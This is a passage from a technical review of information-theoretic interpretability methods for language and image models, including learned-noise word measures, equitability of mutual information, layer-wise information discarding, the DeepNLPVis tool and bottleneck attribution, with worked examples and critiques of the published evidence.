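In a linear layer, *W<sub>i</sub>* is the derivative of the hidden state with respect to word *i*. The rule makes σ<sub>i</sub> inversely proportional to the size of that derivative, so the learned-noise measure ranks the words exactly as the gradient norm does. The same holds approximately for any smooth network if λ is small enough, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. The gradient baseline in the 2019 paper averages absolute derivatives instead of summing their squares, so its ranking could differ slightly from the gradient norm's.

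This result is strange for a method meant to replace gradients. If the learned noise is better, the advantage must come from non-linearity, from noise large enough for non-linearity to matter, or from the normaliser. The normaliser can't change the ranking of words within a layer, so it helps only with comparisons between layers or models.

Learned noise can reflect the effect of large changes to the input, which a gradient does not measure. An example is the hidden state *s* = tanh(*x*), again with *K* = 1, λ = 0.02 and σ<sub>S</sub>² = 1. The tanh function levels off towards 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. Its derivative is about 0.01 at *x* = 3, compared with 1 at *x* = 0, so a gradient score would rate the input at 3 as about 100 times less important than the input at 0. With that derivative, the linear rule would allow noise with a standard deviation of about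 10. But noise that large would often push the input below zero, where *s* is close to −1 rather than 1. The optimiser, starting from small noise, stops at a standard deviation of about 0.9, roughly nine times the value at *x* = 0.

The same example reveals a flaw in the loss. The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty for moving the hidden state is bounded, but the reward for noise keeps growing with σ. The loss therefore has no global minimum, and the usual answer is only a local one. In this case σ would have to reach about 10⁴³ before the loss fell below that local minimum, so the flaw is mostly theoretical at small λ. It applies to many language models, because an LSTM's outputs also lie between −1 and 1 and layer normalisation bounds the length of BERT's vectors. A word that has no effect on the hidden state causes a more practical problem, because no penalty limits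 its noise. An implementation therefore needs an upper limit on σ, and the score of a completely discarded word depends on that limit.

### Words that matter only together

The division into words is the weakest step in the derivation. Suppose the first word of a phrase is "really" or "not" and the second is "good" or "bad", with all four combinations equally likely. If a layer keeps only whether the phrase is positive, it maps "really good" and "not bad" to 1 and "really bad" and "not good" to 0, which is the exclusive-or of two fair bits.

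An observer who sees the output 1 knows the phrase is one of two, so the layer has discarded 1 bit of the original 2. But the first word is still equally likely to be "really" or "not", and the second is still equally likely to be "good" or "bad". The word-level entropies are therefore 1 bit each, and their sum of 2 bits would suggest that the layer has discarded everything, even though it has kept the sentiment of the phrase.

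The two words are independent before the output is known, as Guan and colleagues assume, but not afterwards. For example, if the phrase is positive and the second word is "bad", the first must be "not". In general, the sum of the exact word-level entropies is at least the joint entropy, and the two are equal only if the words are independent given the hidden state.

The learned-noise estimate goes wrong in the opposite direction. To see this, represent each word by +1 or −1 and let *s* = *x*₁*x*₂, a smooth version of the same function. When both inputs are 1, the average squared movement is

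$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1+\varepsilon_1)(1+\varepsilon_2) - 1\right]^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2.$$

With λ = 0.02 and σ<sub>S</sub>² = 1, the best noise is about 0.1 for each word. The two possible values of a word are 2 apart, so noise of 0.1 would almost never turn one into the other. Both words therefore seem well retained, although the hidden state on its own gives no information about either of them.

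The reason is that the method adds noise to the actual sentence. It measures how far one word can move while the others stay near their true values, so it comes closer to measuring what the hidden state adds for someone who already knows the rest of the sentence. In a linear layer, this holds exactly. In the example *s* = 4*x*₁ + *x*₂, the settings correspond to a blur with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the hidden state. An observer who knows *x*₂ can subtract it and recover *x*₁ to within 0.1/4 = 0.025, which is the learned σ₁. An observer who doesn't know *x*₂ can recover *x*₁ much less precisely, because raising *x*₁ by 1 and lowering *x*₂ by 4 leaves the hidden state unchanged. Noise that is independent for each word cannot represent this trade-off between words.

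In the exclusive-or example, an observer who knows one word has no uncertainty left about the other, so the losses add up to 0 bits. The true joint loss is 1 bit, and the word-level definition gives 2 bits. The learned-noise measure approximates the 0-bit figure, although its derivation is meant to give the 2-bit figure.

In real language, words help to predict each other. If a layer keeps "Angeles" and discards the word before it, someone who knows English can guess that the missing word was "Los". The learned-noise measure would still count "Los" as discarded, because it is calculated as if all embeddings were equally plausible beforehand. This may be what a researcher wants to know about the layer, but it doesn't measure how much uncertainty remains about the sentence.

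Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, criticise the original measure for missing relationships between words. Wang also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Their method computes how much information the vector at each word's position contains about every word in the input. It groups neighbouring words into a phrase, such as "a good movie", when their vectors contain similar mixtures of this information. It also estimates how much information passes from one position to another between layers, for example from "n't" to "good", which helps show where words get combined. The method doesn't solve the exclusive-or problem, because each score still links only one input word to one vector, not two words jointly.

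They also object that the noise level has no direction, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. They instead add noise to the vector at a word's position and record the sign of the average change in the prediction score. If the score were a linear function of the vector, the upward and downward changes would cancel and the average would be zero, even for a word with a large effect. The sign therefore comes entirely from the function's curvature. Near the output, the score is often an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, so noise on any word will tend to lower a confident score, and almost every word may seem to support the predicted class.

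### Equal noise in every direction

Each word has a single σ<sub>i</sub> for all *K* dimensions of its embedding, but a layer may keep some dimensions and discard others. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, *a* and *b*. One layer outputs both numbers unchanged, and another outputs √2 times *a* and ignores *b*. The sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so with the same λ and normaliser, both layers get the same σ<sub>i</sub>, although the second has discarded half of the embedding.

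If each dimension had its own σ, the noise on *b* could grow without limit in the second layer, and the measurement would show the lost information. The single σ has to be small enough for the most sensitive direction, so it tends to understate how much a layer discards. A separate σ for every dimension would still miss directions that combine several dimensions, such as the difference between *a* and *b*. It would also require learning 768 values per word for BERT instead of one, from the same noisy estimates of the loss. Cheng and colleagues make a similar compromise with images. Their formula gives every pixel its own σ, but in practice all the pixels in a grid cell share one, for stability and efficiency.

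### One neighbourhood at a time

The learned Gaussian covers only the neighbourhood of one sentence, so it can miss a very different sentence that produces the same hidden state. The layer in the earlier four-word example gives "good" and "great" the same output, but their embeddings may be far apart, and the vectors between them may produce quite different hidden states. If so, the noise around "good" stays small, and the measure does not show that the layer gives both words the same output.

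The opposite error is also possible. If the nearest other word is far away, a layer can tolerate quite a lot of noise while the word remains identifiable. The learned σ<sub>i</sub> would then be fairly large, even though no information about the word's identity has been lost. Both errors arise because the model's real inputs come from a finite table of embeddings, while the noise produces vectors outside it.

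Averaging over many sentences gives a better picture of how the layer usually behaves, but each estimate still covers only its own neighbourhood. Swapping one word for another and comparing the hidden states directly tests whether the two words are interchangeable.

### Which attributes of a word a layer keeps

Guan and colleagues also try to separate a word's general attributes from its specific identity. A layer might keep the fact that "tragic" is a negative adjective without keeping what distinguishes it from other negative adjectives. They represent a concept *c* as a set of words, *X<sub>c</sub>*, which can come from a knowledge base such as DBpedia or Microsoft Concept Graph. The concept "emotional adjective", for example, includes "happy", "sorrowful" and "sad". They then define two scores:

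$$A_i = \log p(x_i|s) - \mathbb{E}_{x'_i\in X_i}\log p(x'_i|s),$$

$$A_c = \mathbb{E}_{x'_i\in X_c}\log p(x'_i|s) - \mathbb{E}_{x'_i\in X_i}\log p(x'_i|s).$$

*A<sub>i</sub>* measures how much better the actual word fits the hidden state than a random word does. *A<sub>c</sub>* does the same for an average word from the concept. Their difference,

$$r_{i,c} = A_i - A_c,$$

is what remains of the word once the concept has been taken away. If *r<sub>i,c</sub>* is small, words from the concept fit the hidden state almost as well as the actual word, so the layer has kept little beyond the concept.

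The random-word baseline appears in both scores and cancels out of *r<sub>i,c</sub>*. If one also uses the learned Gaussian for *p*(*x*′<sub>i</sub>|*s*), as the derivation suggests, the formula becomes very simple:

$$r_{i,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'_i\in X_c}\|x'_i - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared distance between the word's embedding and those of the words in the concept. Suppose that distance is 0.01 between "tragic" and a concept of similar words, and 1 between "tragic" and random words. With σ<sub>i</sub> = 0.1, *A<sub>i</sub>* is 50, *A<sub>c</sub>* is 49.5 and *r<sub>i,c</sub>* is 0.5. If σ<sub>i</sub> rises to 0.2 at a later layer, all three fall to a quarter of these values.

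In this form, the numerator depends only on the embedding table and the layer affects only σ<sub>i</sub>, so the ranking of concepts for a given word is the same at every layer of a model. A fall in *r<sub>i,c</sub>* with depth means only that the word tolerates more noise. It can't show that a layer has started to represent "tragic" as a negative word rather than as an adjective. Testing that would require putting the concept's words into the sentence and measuring how far each one moves the hidden state.

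## Comparing layers and models with the word measure

Guan and colleagues designed the learned-noise measure to compare time steps, layers and models. Their experiments support comparing words within one hidden state and, less firmly, layers within one network. Comparing amounts of information between models also requires a correction for the scale of the embeddings, and their paper does not describe one.

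### Tests on small models

One test used a task with a known answer, reversing sequences of four symbols, a, b, c and d. A two-layer LSTM with attention learned the task with a test accuracy of 81.21 per cent. The model's encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the output and receives its own earlier output at each step. At each step, Guan and colleagues learned the noise for every symbol received so far and plotted σ<sub>i</sub> as a heat map. In one example, after the decoder had received "c" and "b", the last hidden layer mainly retained those two symbols and "a", "b" and "c" from the input. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model uses its latest output to find the matching place in the input, where it can read the next symbol, "a".

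They compared the maps with those from four other methods: gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a perturbation method borrowed from computer vision, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Only LRP failed to show the reversal. The test therefore confirms that learned noise can find a known pattern. Learned noise's only advantage over the three methods that also showed the reversal is that its maps look sharper.

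To compare layers, Guan and colleagues trained a four-layer bidirectional LSTM, with 768 numbers per direction, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The learned-noise maps fade steadily with depth. The perturbation maps also fade, but less steadily. The other three methods show no consistent trend.

The learned-noise measure can increase from one whole layer to the next, even though the data-processing inequality means that information about the input cannot. Suppose two words are independent numbers with variance 1. One layer outputs *x*₁ and 0.1*x*₂, and the next multiplies the second entry by ten. No information is lost or gained, but by the rule for linear layers, the noise allowed on the second word falls by a factor of 7.1. The second word therefore seems to regain 2.8 bits, and the sentence as a whole 2.3. The steady decline that Guan and colleagues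 observed shows that their LSTM's later layers depend less precisely on most words, but it does not show that the measure would detect the right trend in every network.

To compare models, Guan and colleagues trained copies of a three-layer Transformer with different L2 penalties, which discourage large weights. With a penalty of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the last hidden layer retained only "rare" from the "rare bird" sentence. With 5 × 10⁻⁵, it also retained "charm", but not "memorable". They suggest that losing such words may explain the lower accuracy of the heavily penalised models, and they recommend a smaller penalty. Accuracy alone would support the same recommendation, but the map offers a possible reason for it. The gradient and integrated-gradient maps gave no comparable guidance.

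### Four architectures on three datasets

The main comparison covers four models: BERT, an LSTM, a Transformer without pre-training, and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words. The tasks are classifying sentiment (SST-2), judging whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable (CoLA), and judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (QQP).

| Task and score | BERT | LSTM | Transformer | CNN |
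|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 93.23% | 84.86% | 82.45% | 82.00% |
| QQP, accuracy | 91.29% | 86.58% | 76.37% | 80.99% |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.611 | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.099 |

A Matthews correlation of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so three of the four models had learned little about acceptability. On CoLA, the LSTM's map covers almost the whole sentence, which Guan and colleagues attribute to its recurrent structure. But judging acceptability may well require the whole sentence, and a model that performs this badly provides little evidence about which words a model should use.

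They found that BERT separates meaningful words from stopwords such as "the" and "and" in the hidden state that feeds the output. Over 100 sentences from SST-2, the words BERT used most often included "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other models mostly used "and", "the" and "a". The LSTM and CNN tended to use unbroken runs of words, while the two attention-based models used several separate segments.

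They also followed the "rare bird" sentence through the layers. BERT discarded "to" and "it" early and "enough" near the end, but kept "charm" and "memorable". The Transformer treated "to" much like "bird". The LSTM kept the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". Four of the CNN's layers work side by side on runs of words of different widths, so there is no reason to expect a decline from one to the next.

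Guan and colleagues conclude that BERT performs well because it discards meaningless words early, makes sensible use of word attributes and changes little during fine-tuning. These differences accompany better performance, but the experiments cannot show that they cause it. BERT was the only pre-trained model, and pre-training could produce both the cleaner maps and the higher scores. The researchers also did not test whether making BERT keep stopwords would lower its accuracy.

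The attribute analysis followed one word, "unhappiness", in "domestic tension and unhappiness". The remainder *r<sub>i,c</sub>* fell with depth in every model, which Guan and colleagues interpret as a shift from the specific word to its general attributes. The word's closest attribute was "negative emotion" in every model except the Transformer. The plotted attributes nearly coincide for the LSTM and CNN, but Guan and colleagues point out that the largest *r<sub>i,c</sub>* is still more than 1.2 times the smallest. If they computed these scores from the learned Gaussian, that ratio depends only on the embedding table and is not evidence of how the layers process "unhappiness".

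Apart from the word counts and some training curves, nearly all of this evidence is heat maps of selected sentences. Readers can see that a map looks sensible, but they can't tell how often the method would be wrong on other sentences.

### What equitability guarantees

Guan and colleagues based their claim of coherency on a theorem about mutual information. The theorem came out of a dispute over the maximal information coefficient (MIC), a statistic that Reshef and colleagues introduced in 2011. Reshef and colleagues argued that a good measure of dependence should be equitable, meaning that it should give similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes, such as a straight line and a sine wave.

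In a preprint of the paper that Guan and colleagues cite, Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose *y* = *f*(*x*) + *η*, where *η* is noise that depends on *x* only through *f*(*x*). A measure *D* is *R*²-equitable if

$$D[x;y] = g\left(R^2[f(x);y]\right)$$

for some fixed function *g*, whatever *f* is. Here *R*² is the squared correlation between the noisy value and the noiseless one.

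No useful measure can satisfy this definition. If *y* = *x* + *η*, then for any invertible function *h* we can also write *y* = *h*(*x*) + *μ*, where *μ* is the remainder, which the definition also allows as noise. Both equations describe the same data, so *g*(*R*²[*x*;*y*]) must equal *g*(*R*²[*h*(*x*);*y*]). But the correlation changes with *h*, so *g* must be constant, and the measure gives every dataset the same score.

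Kinney and Atwal therefore proposed self-equitability, which requires

$$D[x;y] = D[f(x);y]$$

whenever *y* depends on *x* only through *f*(*x*). Suppose a layer depends on a word only through its sentiment. A self-equitable measure must then find as much dependence between the layer and the word as between the layer and the sentiment. In the earlier four-word example, mutual information gives 1 bit for both.

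The proof for mutual information applies the data-processing inequality twice. Since *f*(*x*) is computed from *x*, it cannot contain more information about *y* than *x* does. But *y* depends on *x* only through *f*(*x*), so *x* cannot contain more than *f*(*x*) does, and the two amounts must be equal. A self-equitable measure also cannot change under an invertible transformation of either variable. MIC changes under some of these transformations, so it is not self-equitable.

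Reshef and colleagues replied in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014) that they had never claimed perfect equitability for MIC, only that it came closer than other statistics in a variety of settings. Kinney and Atwal had also run simulations with 5,000 data points and less smoothing in the estimator than Reshef and colleagues had used, and found that mutual information tracked *R*² much better than MIC did. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015), by the MIC group, accepts that result for the one noise model and sample size Kinney and Atwal tested, but finds estimates of MIC more robust across a wider range of conditions.

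These results are consistent with the proof that exact mutual information is self-equitable, but they show that an estimator can behave quite differently from the quantity it estimates, even with only two variables and thousands of points. Guan and colleagues applied the theorem to an approximation much further from exact mutual information than either group's estimators are.

### The same network with larger embeddings

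Multiplying every embedding in a model by ten and dividing the weights that read them by ten leaves every hidden state unchanged, along with its mutual information with the input. But each word's embedding can now take ten times as much noise, so every σ<sub>i</sub> rises tenfold. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the formula for discarded information gives about 2,551 more bits per word. The learned-noise measure is therefore not self-equitable, because a simple invertible transformation changes its result.

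Dividing by σ<sub>S</sub>² does not help, since it corrects for the scale of the hidden state and not for that of the input. The missing piece is *H*(*X*), which rises by the same 2,551 bits when the embeddings grow. A simple correction is to divide each σ<sub>i</sub> by the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, σ<sub>E</sub>, and report

$$\log_2\frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_i}$$

as the retained information in bits per dimension. For Gaussian embeddings with equal spread in every direction, this is the difference between the entropy of a word before and after seeing the hidden state. It is unchanged by the tenfold rescaling. Reporting bits per dimension also matters, because the small Transformer had 256-dimensional embeddings and BERT's have 768, so totals would differ threefold even if every dimension behaved the same.

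The correction does not make the models fully comparable, because embeddings can spread much further in some directions than in others and a single σ<sub>E</sub> cannot account for that. The choice of λ also affects the comparison. The words that stand out within each map don't depend on the embedding scale, so the finding that BERT separates "charm" from "to" still holds. Differences in overall darkness between models are much less reliable.

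If the penalty in the L2 experiment also shrank the embeddings, uncorrected values of σ<sub>i</sub> would tend to fall, and the heavily penalised models would seem to retain more. Guan and colleagues observed the opposite, so this bias would not explain their result.

### A fixed allowance for every layer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, adapted the measure to images and tried to make layers more comparable. They object that Guan and colleagues set no limit on how far a hidden state may move, so the measurement may cover a different range at each layer. This is partly right, because Guan and colleagues' 2019 loss lets the hidden state move by the same fraction of its variance in every linear layer, but the fraction can differ between non-linear layers.

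Ma and colleagues set the limit from each layer's response to very small noise. They add the same tiny amount of noise to every input and measure how far the hidden state moves. In the notation used so far, with *u* for standard Gaussian noise, the response is

$$\delta_f^2 = \lim_{\xi\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Phi(x+\xi u)-s\|^2}{\xi^2}.$$

They then adjust λ until the learned noise moves the hidden state by an average squared distance of βδ<sub>f</sub>², using the same β for every layer. They set β to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in their experiments, which allows about as much movement as uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 would cause. The optimiser can redistribute that noise, adding more to inputs that matter less.

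For a linear layer, the result is again easy to calculate. If each input *i* is a single number, then

$$\sigma_i^2 = \beta\,\frac{\text{average of } \|W_j\|^2 \text{ over all inputs}}{\|W_i\|^2}.$$

In the earlier example *s* = 4*x*₁ + *x*₂, the average squared weight is 8.5, so σ₁ is 0.73√β and σ₂ is 2.92√β. Multiplying both weights by ten changes neither σ. For *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, both values are √β, and the total discarded information is 1.09 bits lower than for 4*x*₁ + *x*₂.

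With the fixed allowance, however, the total depends only on how unevenly a layer responds to its inputs, as long as the noise is small enough for the layer to be nearly linear. A layer that outputs both *x*₁ and *x*₂ therefore gets the same score as one that outputs only their sum, even though only the second loses information. The allowance also doesn't restore the data-processing inequality. In the example where a layer multiplies 0.1*x*₂ by ten, the total discarded information still falls by 2.3 bits.

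The two normalisers also give different results for a saturated layer, which barely reacts to small changes in any word even though its state differs greatly from one sentence to another. The original normaliser, from Guan and colleagues, compares the noise with those differences between sentences, so the layer tolerates a lot of noise and seems to discard a lot. Ma and colleagues compare the noise with the layer's own small response, which removes most of that effect. Their method is better for finding which inputs a layer favours, while the original retains more information about the layer's overall sensitivity.

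Ma and colleagues tested their method on VGG-16, an image network they had trained to recognise birds. They divided one layer's weights by four and multiplied the next layer's by four, so the output stayed the same. This changed the gradient-based scores but not those from their method. The 2019 normaliser should also pass this test, since it corrects for a layer's overall scale.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues reported a more informative experiment in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the paper. They deliberately damaged networks by inserting a block that squeezed the features through eight channels, with no connection around it, and then retraining them. The damaged networks usually discarded more information than the originals, with a marked rise at the inserted block, where the researchers knew a loss ought to appear.

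They also supplied some of the numerical evidence that the 2019 word maps lacked. When they used the scores to locate birds in photographs, high-scoring pixels covered 0.493 of the bounding box for ResNet-50, compared with 0.355 for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method. For VGG-16, the figures were 0.578 and 0.507. This is evidence that the scores identify relevant pixels, but it does not test whether the amounts are comparable between layers.

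Embedding scale is not a problem for images, because every network receives the same pixels. For language models, β would have to grow with the variance of each model's embeddings, and σ<sub>i</sub> would still have to be divided by σ<sub>E</sub>. A model with embeddings ten times larger would then get the same scores as the original.

### Words a layer uses and words one can recover

Even if a hidden state does not depend on an input, it may be possible to work out that input from the others, so Ma and colleagues use two measures. The one described above, first called strict information discarding and later computational information discarding, concerns how much of each input goes into computing the hidden state. The other, reconstruction uncertainty, concerns how well a separate decoder network can rebuild the input from the hidden state.

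To measure reconstruction uncertainty, they train a decoder to minimise the squared difference between the original image and its reconstruction. They then add noise to the input, again limiting the hidden state's movement to βδ<sub>f</sub>², and record how far each reconstructed pixel is from the original. The logarithm of that error replaces log σ<sub>i</sub> in the entropy formula.

The two can disagree completely. If a network gives zero weight to one pixel of a white wall, that pixel's strict discarding is infinite, but a decoder can fill it in from the white pixels around it. The earlier example of "Los" before "Angeles" is a similar case in text. Conversely, a layer that outputs only the sum of all pixels uses every pixel, yet no decoder can recover any single pixel reliably.

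Pruning shows why both measures are useful. When Ma and colleagues removed weights from VGG-16, strict discarding fell but reconstruction uncertainty changed little. The smaller network depended more on redundant pixels, but its features allowed about as good a reconstruction as before. Someone who measured only strict discarding might have concluded that pruning helped the network retain more of the image.

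Reconstruction uncertainty depends on the decoder. Ma and colleagues used the same decoder design throughout, with six residual blocks, and found that other designs made little difference. Measuring a language model would require a text decoder, and a strong one might fill in missing words using patterns of English it had learned, so the result would partly measure the decoder.

Cheng and colleagues use the same log σ<sub>i</sub> formula, as does *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022), to study knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Ma and colleagues found that an image network trained this way discarded less of its input than one trained normally. They warn that the distilled network may also be more sensitive to noise, because it learned mainly from the larger network and took in less of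 the noisy information in real training data.

### DeepNLPVis

Li and colleagues built a version of the word measure into DeepNLPVis, an interactive tool for finding out why a text classifier makes mistakes. They first surveyed students and professional developers and received 38 complete responses. Only 34.2 per cent of respondents used tools made for understanding models, while 89.5 per cent relied on watching the training loss. Most (78.9 per cent) had difficulty finding problems in the training data, and 84.2 per cent were interested in a tool that could compare different kinds of models.

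The tool's main score is a word's contribution to the prediction, which Li and colleagues define as the mutual information between the vector at the word's position and the prediction score. They attribute the idea to Guan and colleagues, whose 2019 measure instead quantifies how much of an input word a hidden state retains, whether or not the prediction depends on it. So if the contribution of "film" falls in a late layer, the layer may still retain the word.

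To estimate the contribution of word *i*, they add noise to its vector *h<sub>i</sub>* and calculate

$$\Delta s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\phi(h_i+\varepsilon_i)-s}{\sigma_s}\right],$$

where φ is the rest of the network, *s* is now the prediction score and σ<sub>s</sub> is its standard deviation. The size of Δ*s<sub>i</sub>* is the contribution, and its sign is supposed to indicate which class the word supports. They treat a word as irrelevant if the size is below a margin, usually 0.02, which experts chose by checking whether the resulting word lists looked right.

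The sign of Δ*s<sub>i</sub>* depends on the curvature of the score, which is the problem discussed earlier. The size has a related problem, because Li and colleagues use the learned noise level for each word, and the optimiser gives less noise to words with more influence. If the score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the word vectors and the noise is small, the lower noise cancels the greater influence. Every word with any influence then gets the same Δ*s<sub>i</sub>*, however large its weights. Real networks are more complicated, and the published maps do distinguish between words, but the formula doesn't guarantee in general that a larger Δ*s<sub>i</sub>* means a more influential word.

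The tool groups words into phrases using context vectors, which are lists of word information. These vectors are closer to the 2019 question. Each layer's grouping starts from the previous layer's, and in one example "a good movie" becomes a phrase by layer 7. The tool displays the phrases together with the flow of information between words.

These displays helped an expert compare BERT with an LSTM on a long sentence that begins "if this sappy script was the best the contest received". In BERT, the phrase containing "best" looked positive at layer 6 and turned negative at layer 7, when information arrived from "if". In the LSTM, information moved more locally, and the correct prediction depended largely on strongly negative words such as "reject" and "bad". This account is plausible, but it is based on one sentence and on signs that may be unreliable.

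The experts then tried to improve the models. One thought BERT's last layers gave too little weight to words such as "love" and "bad", and added small trainable modules to the last four layers. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 93.23 to 93.92 per cent. Another expert trained the LSTM to imitate BERT, which raised its accuracy from 88.53 to 89.33 per cent. Li and colleagues call these test results, but the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers for the 872 validation sentences, not for the 1,821 test sentences. The gains therefore seem to be six and seven more correct answers. Both techniques are standard ways to improve a model, and the study did not include a comparison with experts who worked without the tool.

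The errors the experts found in the training data are more convincing, because anyone can check them without trusting the measure. In SST-2, "dvd" appeared in 39 negative examples and only 14 positive ones, and BERT had learned to treat it as negative. Two nearly identical phrases, "a superficial way" and "the superficial way", had opposite labels. After the expert corrected two labels, removed "dvd" and one other word from the data and fine-tuned BERT again, it correctly classified eight examples it had previously got wrong.

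## Finding which words a prediction depends on

A hidden state can preserve a word that has no effect on the model's prediction. To find the words that do, bottleneck attribution replaces as much of the hidden state with noise as it can without changing the prediction, then attributes the prediction to the positions where information had to be kept. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for images, and *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to BERT.

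### Mixing a hidden state with noise

The method works on one input and one layer of a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. Let *S* be the layer's output, which Jiang and colleagues call *X*. The bottleneck passes on a mixture instead:

$$T = \mu S + (1-\mu)\,\varepsilon.$$

Each entry of *S* has its own μ between 0 and 1. The entry passes unchanged at μ = 1, and noise replaces it completely at μ = 0. The noise *ε* is Gaussian with the entry's usual mean and variance, so later layers still receive values of a typical size.

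The method learns μ by minimising

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta\,L_I,$$

where *L<sub>CE</sub>* is the task loss, which is low when the model still predicts the target class from *T*. *L<sub>I</sub>* is an upper bound on *I*(*S*;*T*), the information that gets through, and β sets its price. Both papers start with μ at about 0.993, so that almost everything passes. They take ten optimisation steps, each with ten differently noised copies of the input, which makes 100 noisy runs per explanation. Adding up the information cost of all the entries at a token's position gives that token's score.

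### The cost of one entry

The cost follows from the KL divergence between two Gaussians. Suppose an entry has mean *m* and standard deviation σ over many inputs, and its value for this input is *s*. Its standardised activation is *z* = (*s* − *m*)/σ. Given *s*, the mixture *T* has mean *m* + μσ*z* and standard deviation (1 − μ)σ. The bound compares this distribution with the pure noise *Q*, which has mean *m* and standard deviation σ. For Gaussians with means *a* and *m* and standard deviations *v* and σ, the divergence is

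$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{v} + \frac{v^2 + (a-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Substituting *v* = (1 − μ)σ and *a* − *m* = μσ*z* gives the cost:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\mu)^2 + \mu^2 z^2 - 1 - 2\ln(1-\mu)\right].$$

The result is in nats, about 1.44 bits each, because the logarithm is natural. At *z* = 1, it is 0.44 nats for an entry with μ = 0.5 and 2.21 nats for one with μ = 0.9. Pure noise gives zero. The result grows without limit as μ approaches 1, for the same reason that exact mutual information can be infinite in a noiseless network. Unusual activations give larger values, such as 5.45 nats at *z* = 3 and μ = 0.9. Even an average activation gives 1.81 nats at μ = 0.9, because learning that an activation is average is informative.

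### Why the cost is an upper bound

The exact mutual information would compare *T* with its true overall distribution, *P<sub>T</sub>*, which nobody can compute because it requires an integral over all possible hidden states. Using *Q* instead changes the result by a known amount:

$$I(S;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[D(P_{T|S}\,\|\,Q)\right] - D(P_T\,\|\,Q).$$

The last term is a KL divergence and so cannot be negative. Leaving it out can only make the estimate too high. (Jiang and colleagues print this term with *P<sub>T</sub>* and *Q* swapped, which breaks the equation but not the bound.)

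For a Gaussian entry with μ = 0.5, the bound overestimates the information, giving 0.44 nats instead of 0.35, because *T* has only half the variance that *Q* assumes. If a second entry is an exact copy of the first, but with separate noise, the bound doubles to 0.89 nats while the true information rises only to 0.55, because the bound treats all entries as independent.

If the upper bound for an entry is zero, none of its information reaches the later layers, and if the model still makes the same prediction, it did not need that information. But Schulz and colleagues point out that the model may still use the information when no noise is added. For example, a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" may need only one of them to be classified as positive, so the optimiser can discard the other.

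The optimiser is also given the class it should preserve. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a typical bottleneck raised accuracy from 76.0 to 98.4 per cent, because it removed evidence against the correct class. The scores therefore show what is enough to support the target class, and can omit words that counted against that class in the original prediction.

Schulz and colleagues say that measuring their scores in bits has the advantage of allowing comparison between models. That seems too strong, since the values depend on β, the layer and the quality of the Gaussian approximation. The published figures may also have a scaling problem. At the starting value of μ, the formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per entry, but their table for ResNet-50 lists 2.5.

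### A word can be retained and get no credit

The learned-noise measure of Guan and colleagues limits noise by how much it changes the hidden state, whereas bottleneck attribution limits noise by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for a review's sentiment and another for whether it concerns a film or a book, and the classifier uses only the sentiment entry. Noise on the word "film" changes the hidden state, so the learned-noise measure counts the word as retained. Bottleneck attribution can replace the topic entry with noise without changing the prediction, so it assigns no importance to "film".

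Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A low bottleneck score is therefore not evidence that a layer has discarded a word, so it does not establish that private text is unrecoverable from a hidden state.

### Choosing β and the layer

If β is too small, almost everything passes through the bottleneck, so the scores are little help in finding what the prediction depends on. Noise replaces everything when β is too large. Schulz and colleagues found that β = 1/*k* and 10/*k* worked well on images, where *k* is the number of entries in the layer. At 100/*k* the bottleneck also removed useful evidence, and accuracy fell to 42.7 per cent. At 1000/*k* the heat map was uniform and the probability of the correct class was zero.

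Jiang and colleagues mostly used β = 10⁻⁵. A small β makes sense because the information term is a sum over many entries. A 200-token review has 153,600 entries in one of BERT's layers, so an average of 0.1 nats per entry adds up to 15,360 nats. Multiplying by β gives 0.15, which is comparable to an ordinary classification loss. With β at 10⁻⁶ or below, their results looked much like those from using the raw hidden state as the score.

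The choice of layer is harder, because bottleneck attribution scores positions rather than words. By layer 9, attention may have copied "not" into the vector at "good". The bottleneck could then replace the vector at "not" with noise without changing the prediction, even though the prediction still depends on that word. At BERT's last layer, the classifier reads only the special marker token, so the bottleneck could replace the vector at every word with noise.

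An early layer keeps words more separate, but the Gaussian approximation is less accurate there. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) finds that the approximation is most accurate at the deepest hidden layer. For images, the paper fits a bottleneck at a deep layer, then searches for noise on the input that produces the same deep features. It uses the result to guide a final bottleneck on the input. The same idea could score words instead of positions in a language model.

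### Results on images

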